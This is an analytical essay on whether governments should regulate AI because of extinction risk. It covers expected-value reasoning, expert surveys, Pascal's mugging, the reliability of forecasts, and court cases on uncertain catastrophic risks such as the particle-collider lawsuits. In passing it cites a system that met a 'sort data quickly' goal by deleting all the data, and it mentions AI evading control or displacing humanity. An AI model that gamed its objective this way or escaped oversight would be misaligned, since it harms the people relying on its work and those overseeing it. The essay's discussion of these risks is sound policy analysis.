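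1 billion people × 1 billion years / 100 years = 10^16 lives

That is more than a million future people for each person alive today. Bostrom considers the figure conservative, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. He then imagines lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million:

10^16 × 1/100,000,000 = 100 million lives

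Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes the passage in which Bostrom draws this conclusion. Few ordinary good causes can match the expected value of reducing existential risk. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated in 2021 that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids had cost 14 cents per expected life saved, compared with about $5,000 for some of the best charities in poor countries.

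Expected-value estimates are far larger when they count computer minds. A forum post, *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, multiplies 1.4 × 10^52 future lives by a risk reduction of about 2 in 10 trillion per dollar, which gives 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar. The post disputes this reasoning.

Bostrom's argument depends on the moral premises that future lives count as much as present ones, that their value adds up without limit, and that it is a loss if people never come into existence. Many people reject the last premise because someone who is never born isn't there to be harmed.

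### Counting only people alive today

Safety researchers can still make an argument without counting future generations. About eight billion people are alive now, so cutting extinction risk by 1 in 100 million would save 80 lives in expectation. At $13.7 million per life, that is worth $1.1 billion, which would justify a fairly expensive rule, but the benefit no longer outweighs most other goods. If only living people count, a policy would have to lower the risk by 1.25 percentage points to save as many expected lives as Bostrom's tiny reduction.

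The argument based on people alive today therefore works only if the risk is substantial and policy can substantially reduce it. Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending is of this kind, as are most recent public warnings. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That estimate implies more than 800 million expected deaths.

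### How likely the researchers think it is

Hubinger's estimate is not unusual among people who work on AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a figure he finds absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about half (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). The organisers of the interview series in which Nanda and Irving spoke admit that their sample is not representative. People also often go into AI safety because they already think the danger is serious.

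Surveys reach more people, though their questions are rarely the same. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts in particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They exchanged arguments and earned money for good forecasts and persuasive reasoning.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. Its newest results appeared in September 2026 but date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses. It adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel,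 which answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

| Who and when | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
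| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.13% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100, if AI progresses slowly | 2% |
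| The same panel | The same, if AI progresses rapidly | 10% |

Estimates depend as much on the outcome in question as on the group surveyed. The AI experts of 2022 thought a catastrophe was four times as likely as near-extinction. AI Impacts counts permanent disempowerment along with extinction, so its 10% figure covers more than the chance that everyone dies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean answer in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, over three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. In the next round, a quarter of researchers put the chance at 25% or more.

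AI Impacts' median estimate doubled between 2023 and 2024, but it is hard to say whether experts have become more worried overall. The 2026 panel gave a catastrophe a 10% chance even if AI progresses rapidly, slightly less than a different group of experts gave in 2022 without that condition. The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster said 70%. California's legal definition of a catastrophe uses a similar death threshold but adds other conditions.

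*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the average estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% implies about 30 million expected deaths at today's population, so the total risk is not tiny under any of these typical estimates.

The disagreement persisted in a 2023 follow-up to the tournament, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which 22 people with opposing views discussed their differences. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. He describes one camp that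 sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't. Unfamiliarity with safety ideas may make the first camp complacent, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read about safety.

The way researchers ask the question can also change the answer enormously. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, cites a survey of college graduates, run alongside the tournament, in which the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for the odds in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments shouldn't use such forecasts at all, but many safety researchers dispute this.

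### What one policy can change

A high total risk does not show that any particular rule is worthwhile. What counts is the difference the rule makes:

benefit = (risk without the rule − risk with the rule) × loss

Suppose the total risk of extinction is 10% and a testing rule removes a thousandth of it. The risk falls by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, which saves an expected 800,000 lives, counting only people now alive. If the total risk is 0.38%, the same proportional cut saves about 30,000. I made up the figure of a thousandth, and surveys provide almost no evidence about how large the real reduction would be.

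Estimates of total risk don't show how much a given policy would reduce that risk, and people who agree about the danger may disagree about the remedy. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

A few forecasts compare two situations. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Using this forecast to argue for regulation would also require his estimate for a world with regulation.

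The 2026 panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Suppose a rule shifts one percentage point of probability from rapid to slow progress. If the pace itself causes the difference in risk, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,250. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, that saves at least 640,000 expected lives at today's population. The causal assumption is a large one, since the forecasters were comparing two imagined worlds and not the effects of a law. A rule could even raise the risk by moving development to a less careful company.

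Even on optimistic assumptions, a single donor reduces the risk by a minute amount. By the forum post's estimate, $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 4,600, so $100 lowers it by about 1 in 46 billion. A safety researcher can therefore truthfully say that the danger is large while asking someone to pay for a tiny chance of averting it. Paying for that chance is not irrational in itself, since people also fasten a seat belt for a short drive, although it will almost certainly make no difference.

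### Thorstad's objection to the stakes

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument but thinks Bostrom and others have greatly exaggerated what survival is worth. His simplest model gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to enjoy 1/*r* centuries, counting this one. A policy that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk lowers the risk by *f* × *r*, so its value is:

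(*f* × *r*) × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Even removing all of it is worth only one century of human life, because later centuries remain just as dangerous. At ten billion lives a century, cutting the risk by a thousandth, from 20% to 19.98%, would be worth ten million lives. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the same cut would be worth two trillion.

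In a second version, life gets better by the same amount each century. The value of the policy is then *f* × *v* / *r*, so eliminating all of this century's risk is worth at most five times *v* if the risk is 20%, but 500 times *v* if it is 0.2%. A higher estimate of the risk therefore weakens the case for astronomical stakes. Harris, in *Summary*, stresses that on Thorstad's view reducing a severe risk is still important, but not overwhelmingly important.

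Thorstad also objects to treating a change in this century's risk as a change in the risk over all time. Bostrom's 10^16 people can exist only if humanity lasts ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long at a constant level of risk, the risk must be below about 1 in 540,000 per century, and one good AI law would not reduce it that far.

Defenders of Bostrom reply that the risk won't stay constant. They think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, perhaps because well-designed AI will help prevent disasters. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, surviving this century would give humanity an expected 10,000 more centuries, or 10^14 lives, and the cut from 20% to 19.98% would be worth 20 billion lives. The reply is coherent, but it makes the enormous estimate depend on a forecast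 about the next million years. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good evidence for such a deep and lasting fall in risk.

His criticism does not affect the argument about living people, because if AI kills everyone in 2035, the victims' loss does not depend on how dangerous the twenty-third century would have been.

### Pascal's mugging

Someone who lets enormous stakes make up for any small probability is easy to exploit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a story. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to return the next day and use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth more than the wallet, so Pascal hands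 it over. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

Pascal's choice is an example of fanaticism. Most people think he has made a mistake, but it is surprisingly hard to say where. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain the difficulty in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values". Imagine a choice between saving one life for certain and a 99% chance of saving ten. The gamble seems better. A chance only slightly lower than 99% of saving 100 seems better still. Each step below multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten:

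| Steps taken | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 2 | 98% | 100 |
| 100 | 37% | 10^100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 10^1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 540 million | 10^2,000 |

If every step is an improvement, and if being better carries over from one step to the next, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. There are two ways to avoid this conclusion, and both are uncomfortable. One is to say that at some step, no increase in the number saved can make up for a slightly lower chance of saving them. The other is to say that B can be better than A, and C better than B, without C being better than A.

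AI safety researchers who put the risk at 10% often object that the comparison with Pascal's mugging is unfair, and they are right about the total risk. The comparison still has some force against arguments that multiply a tiny marginal effect on that risk by 10^16 future lives to outweigh everything else.

### Ways out

One response is to believe extravagant claims less. If the mugger promises a thousand times more, Pascal can become more than a thousand times as doubtful, and then the bigger promise is worth less to him. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out a version for donors in 2011. Suppose past experience suggests that programmes of some kind save about zero lives per $1 million on average, with a standard deviation of ten, and that the likely error in a new estimate is as large as the estimate itself. If both follow bell curves, a claim of *x*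 lives should be adjusted to:

100*x* / (100 + *x*²)

The adjustment reduces a claim of ten lives to five, a claim of 100 to about one, and a claim of 1,000 to a tenth of a life. Phillips-Robins recommends this kind of adjustment to agencies. It works less well if the true effects of programmes have a fat tail, so that a few really are thousands of times better than the rest. It also gives no reason to doubt the number of people already alive, which nobody invented to support an argument.

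Another response is to ignore probabilities below a cut-off. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because a man of 56 had roughly that chance of dying within a day and did not worry about it. American agencies do something similar when they round a small and uncertain risk down to zero.

Any such cut-off is arbitrary, and its result depends on how the danger is divided up. If AI could cause a catastrophe in 100 different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, someone using Buffon's rule would ignore all of them, although together they amount to about 1 in 1,000. Similarly, the chance that one donor's $100 prevents a catastrophe would fall far below the cut-off, while the chance for a foundation that gave $1 billion at once would be above it. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in "Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future" that ignoring tiny probabilities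 doesn't defeat the case for giving priority to the far future. One difficulty she raises is that many people can each have a negligible chance of making a difference but a considerable chance together.

A third possibility is that value has an upper limit. If no outcome can be worth more than saving a trillion lives, a chance below 1 in a trillion can never outweigh saving one life for certain, and the steps in the table stop being improvements. This would block the mugger's argument without weakening the case for protecting eight billion living people. But as the total gets close to the limit, saving another billion people adds almost no value. Hayden Wilkinson raises another problem in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022). If past lives count towards the limit, the importance of what we do now could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt.

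Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. That is a respectable position in philosophy, but a government would find it hard to follow. Lobbyists could win any argument by describing a larger payoff. And if every option has some tiny chance of an infinitely good result, all of them have infinite expected value, so the calculation can't rank them.

### The same argument before a court or an agency

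Suppose a regulator wants to close an AI company because of an untested theory. She thinks there is a 1 in a billion chance that closing it will prevent human extinction. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the closure would save ten million lives in expectation, so Bostrom's reasoning supports it.

The law would probably stop her. The court in *Pfizer* would ask whether she had more than conjecture, but expected-value reasoning sets no minimum standard of evidence, and weak evidence matters only if it leads her to lower the probability. On Alexy's scale, where the highest score is 4, even extinction would score only 1 with evidence this thin, while a serious burden on the company would score 4. An American agency that counted only the 340 million people in the United States would value the closure at about $4.7 million, unless it rounded the risk down to zero.

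Rights have no special place in the calculation. A company's freedom to do business, an employee's privacy and a researcher's freedom of speech count only through the good or harm that comes of them. Many people who accept Bostrom's argument also believe that governments must respect such rights, but they need a separate principle to justify that belief.

A court applying a legal test can uphold a company's rights without considering how the decision affects people abroad or not yet born, who are not parties to the case. Expected-value reasoning at least requires analysts to count the effects on those people.

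The conflict is much less sharp for a regulator who believes the total risk is 10% and that her rule would remove a thousandth of it. Her argument doesn't depend on future generations or tiny probabilities, because the rule would save 800,000 lives in expectation, enough to justify a heavy burden under almost any test. She would still have to convince the court that both numbers were more than guesses.

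## How good the evidence must be

A regulator who restricts AI because of a 10% risk of catastrophe will have to explain where the 10% came from. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can explain such a figure well enough for governments to rely on it.

### The case against the forecasts

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* begins with an invented forecast of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would ask for the evidence, because a number alone is no reason to believe a forecast. A forecaster could try to justify it with past cases, a theory or her own judgment.

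Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident by looking at accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the group takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Researchers have proposed reference classes for extinction from AI, including the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

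Theory is a good guide to asteroid risk because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. AI forecasters have no comparable data. Some have tried to estimate how much computation a human-level AI would need by guessing how much the brain performs, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

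The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgment. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the organisers' graph. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, even after months of debate. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the forecasters' reasons, one of which was that AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity. They doubt that such speculation makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's, though they don't object to the speculation itself.

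### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster who can't explain her estimate of a very unlikely event can't rely on her record instead.

Two hypothetical forecasters predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she would give 1% to a one-in-a-million event. The logarithmic score rates each forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. How many forecasts would it take to have a 95% chance that the perfect forecaster has the better score?

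The two methods give different answers for only 1% of events. On those events, the perfect forecaster's average advantage is itself only about 0.01 points, so over all events it is roughly:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 points per forecast

Luck affects the scores much more than the advantage does. The scores have a variance of about 0.1, so the typical error in an average of *N* scores is √(0.1/*N*). That error falls to 0.0001 after ten million forecasts, and it has to be well below the advantage for the advantage to be detectable. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore estimate that detecting it would take around a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which squares the forecaster's error, it would take around a trillion.

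These figures are so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the same assumptions. If every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So a patient organiser could catch someone who exaggerates small risks. The more serious problem is that AI catastrophe has no reference class. The organiser would have to use events that happen fairly often somewhere, such as bank failures or rare storms, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to AI.

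Scoring rules may also push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Someone who thinks the risk could be anywhere from one in a million to 1% therefore has a reason to choose a figure near the top of that range.

### What the state owes the people it restricts

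Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments limiting people's freedom because of such forecasts, though not to researchers publishing them or companies using them. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and that officials must be able to justify their decisions to the public. If a government banned the publication of model weights, for example, it would have to explain to the companies and researchers who would have used them why they should go without them because of a speculative danger. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants the restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this is one-sided.

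Narayanan and Kapoor add that officials may not know what to do with the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. The two would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect would increase the risk of catastrophe, and to choose policies that make sense under a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" calls this approach resilience and includes in it better incident reporting and stronger defences against cyberattacks. They also accept forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

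One reader commented that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Their test for good policies is also too narrow, because it rules out any measure whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe, however little it costs and however large the catastrophe. Nobody would buy fire insurance by that test, because it is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible.

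Another reader objected that the risk without a safety rule is hard to define, which is a problem for defenders of the forecasts. Companies already try to make their models controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. There is no obvious way to separate that work from safety work, so a forecast of "the risk from AI" may not specify which precautions it assumes.

### Replies in defence of estimating

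Supporters of forecasting answer that we can't avoid making estimates. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" has also made a forecast, just a vaguer one. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to such phrases, their answers varied widely. With numbers, we can also follow how opinion changes. While newspaper commentators contradicted each other, the estimated chance on Metaculus that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion.

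This is a good argument for writing probabilities down, but it doesn't show that the probabilities of AI catastrophe are accurate. Russia had invaded Ukraine before, its troops were visible at the border, and the forecasters found out within weeks whether they were right.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues more directly that if the state could never act on beliefs that reasonable people reject, much existing law would be invalid. Governments have long regulated climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. That claim is doubtful, since the median in the latest survey at the time was only 5%, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. He thinks uncertainty alone should not prevent regulation, though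 policymakers might still reject a rule that gives up too many benefits.

Tokson also denies that forecasters have no past cases to use. He divides extinction from AI into three steps, and finds some history for each:

- People build AI that is more capable than humans in general. Narrower systems already beat them at chess and Go.
- Its goals conflict with ours. One system that was supposed to sort data quickly found that the fastest way was to delete it all.
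- It displaces us. Since humans came to dominate the Earth's ecosystems, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

In Tokson's method, a forecaster estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the estimates. Someone who chooses 50%, 20% and 10% gets a total of 1%, while someone who chooses 10%, 5% and 2% gets 0.01%. Their estimates for each step differ by at most a factor of five, but their totals differ by a factor of 100. The method is useful for showing people where they disagree, but it gives a regulator little reason to trust the total.

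*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986 engineers led by Roger Boisjoly warned NASA not to launch the shuttle in cold weather, and it broke apart soon after take-off. Like AI forecasters, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper is right that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed expert judgments, but the engineers had better evidence than AI forecasters have. They had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and could explain how the cold would make them fail.

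Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Since regulators can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee, she would rely more on insurance and on compensation after the harm has happened. This could work for a faulty medical program, but not for a disaster that kills a million people, because no developer could afford the compensation and most of the victims would be dead.

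The strength of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on the policy. It is a strong argument against stopping AI development on the basis of a survey's median estimate of 10%, but a much weaker one against having developers test their models, since the tests would supply some of the missing evidence at a modest cost.

### What American courts ask of an agency

American courts have often had to decide how much evidence an agency needs about a danger it can't measure. Their answer depends on whether the agency wants to act on the danger or disregard it.

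In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, the US Supreme Court struck down a new limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, in workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit from ten parts per million to one. It had assumed that no level was safe and had not shown how dangerous the old limit was. The leading opinion, which four justices joined, said that the agency must first find that workers probably faced a "significant" risk. It said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be.

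The agency didn't need scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions about the data, "risking error on the side of overprotection rather than underprotection", according to a passage quoted by Johnson (2017) in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*.

The Benzene case interpreted a statute on workplace safety, so it doesn't bind a regulator of AI. It would also be a poor model for one. Its examples concern the risk to one person. If an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million of the world's eight billion people, each person's risk from it is:

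1/10,000 × 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80 million

That risk looks close to the risk from the chlorinated water, although the expected toll is 100 deaths. A court that considered only individual risk would miss what makes a catastrophe different.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission disregard a possible danger. The commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would release no radiation once in permanent storage, but nobody could be sure of this because no permanent store existed. The Court allowed the assumption because it served a limited purpose and the commission had discussed the uncertainty openly and made deliberately pessimistic assumptions elsewhere. The Court added that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions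 at the frontiers of science.

This deference has limits. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), a federal appeals court in Washington set aside the commission's finding that power plants could safely store used fuel for 60 years after their licences expired. The commission had dismissed fires in the storage pools as very unlikely, without examining what a fire would do. The court held that an agency must consider both the probability of a harm and its consequences, unless the harm is so "remote and speculative" that its probability is effectively zero. The commission had also failed to consider what would happen if the government never built a permanent store.

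An agency may therefore treat a small risk as zero if it explains why, but it may not skip analyzing the consequences just because the probability is low. This would be a good rule for AI, where people often dismiss a catastrophe as unlikely without asking how bad it would be. But the rule comes from a law on environmental reviews of federal actions. It doesn't apply when a private company releases a model, and it requires an agency only to study the harm, not prevent it. In 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer more to agencies in such reviews.

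### The end of the world in court

The closest legal precedents for the risk of extinction from AI concern the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva run by the European physics laboratory CERN. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth.

Physicists kept changing their reasons for thinking CERN's new collider was safe. Johnson recounts that in 1999 they said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the new one might make them. CERN then argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory behind this argument cast doubt on it. A 2008 paper relied on several arguments, including the survival of certain dense stars that such black holes should have destroyed if they were dangerous.

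Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the collider. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) calls this the world's most extreme request for a preliminary injunction, and notes that the most relevant evidence was at the centre of a black hole, where nobody could observe it. No American judge had to assess that evidence. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii granted the government's motion to dismiss. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges held that Wagner had no right to sue, because "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. The United States also had no control over CERN, so an order against the American government would not have protected him.

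The German case dealt more fully with evidence. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 km from the collider, wanted her government to use its influence at CERN to limit the energy of the experiments. She feared that the Earth might otherwise have less than five years left. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG 2010) refused to hear her complaint, but its reasons favour precaution. It said that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible route to catastrophe, or experts can't completely rule it out, the authorities must take suitable precautions. A scientific project may go ahead only if an "apocalyptic" outcome is practically excluded.

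Her complaint failed because she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come ...", in the court's words as given in English by the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). Someone who issues such a warning must address the arguments against it and must not contradict well-established knowledge in the field. She had relied partly on ideas that nobody had published or even outlined. It was also not enough to demand that the government prove her wrong.

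She had to do all of this however large the disaster she feared. Otherwise, the BVerfG reasoned, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning. The court distinguished her case from its earlier nuclear power cases, in which everyone agreed that the radioactive material was deadly and disagreed only about whether engineers could contain it.

Requiring an explanation of how the disaster could happen is a better answer to Pascal's mugging than a fixed cut-off for small probabilities. A larger disaster lowers the probability that the state may tolerate, but it does not lower the standard of explanation. However much the mugger promises, he fails because he can't explain how his magic works. *Pfizer* likewise let European regulators act on an uncertain danger but not on conjecture.

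Warnings about AI would do better under the German test. Researchers have published detailed accounts of how a model might help make a weapon or evade control, and some people who build the models take these accounts seriously. A claimant would probably still lose, because she would have to show that the state had done nothing or that its measures were completely inadequate, and the AI Act already imposes duties on developers.

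The judges in the collider litigation let governments do nothing, while the judges in *Pfizer* let the EU institutions impose a ban. Both left the scientific dispute to the public authorities. A government that takes its evidence seriously will often win in court whether or not it acts, so these precedents are more useful to a regulator as guidance on how to reach a decision than on whether to intervene.

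### When the safety argument is wrong

Deferring to experts is riskier when they claim that a disaster is almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability only if its argument is sound. The full probability also has to include the possibility of a mistake:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

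Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second part of the formula is then one in a million, about a thousand times larger than the report's own figure, so the original calculation hardly affects the result.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying errors. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got one of 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman.

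The cosmic-ray argument for the safety of RHIC, the accelerator that Posner discussed, also had a flaw. It relied on Earth's survival of similar natural collisions, but even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone asking the question would be on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument in 2005, five years after RHIC started running. The corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion per year.

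Ord and colleagues then turned to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths for the experiments, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk of disaster had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety report was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the report.

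Their conclusion may be too pessimistic. A mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger, and most flawed arguments for safety probably concern things that are safe anyway. The collider has now run for years without incident, though this is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because in one scenario in the 2008 paper a black hole would take 300,000 years to consume the Earth. The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, since both would have to fail, and the 2008 paper combined three arguments.

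The same reasoning applies to an AI company that claims its safeguards reduce the risk of catastrophe to one in a million. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the company's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is at least 1 in 100,000. But doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates. Someone with an argument for a 99% chance of extinction should lower the figure to allow for a mistake, though an estimate of 10% would change much less.

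### Who checks the safety case

A judge can't recalculate the physics of black holes or the behaviour of a neural network, so Johnson suggests that she examine the people who produced the safety argument. She should ask whether their careers depend on the answer, how their organisation treats dissent and how many steps the argument has, because each step is another chance for bias to enter. She can also compare what the experts say about their own experiment with what they say elsewhere.

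CERN would have done poorly by this standard, though that does not show that its collider was dangerous. All five members of its safety group worked in its theory division, and one of the physicists who worked on its safety reviews later called them a "foregone conclusion". According to a magazine report that Johnson cites, CERN told its officials to say that the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small.

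Kent found similar problems with RHIC. As he understood it, the American government relied partly on the draft that the physicists revised after his objection when it authorised the experiments, and Brookhaven was still directing visitors to that draft in 2003. He also criticised the "asteroid test", which accepts a new risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of a huge asteroid impact, about one in a billion per year. A company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

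His own test is simpler. If a safety argument shows only that the risk is below some limit, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly at that limit. This test is hard for AI developers to meet because they usually don't give a limit for the risk. They report that a model has not reached a certain level of ability, and the regulator has to work out what that means for the chance of disaster.

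The warnings about CERN came mainly from outsiders, while insiders were reassuring, but many of the warnings about AI come from employees and executives of the companies that build the models. A judge applying Johnson's questions would take such warnings more seriously, because the speakers seem to be arguing against their own interests. She should also consider that a warning about a product's enormous power can help to sell it.

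### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which nearly 100 experts wrote with the backing of 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" for regulators. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for stronger evidence, AI may advance so suddenly that they have no time left to prepare.

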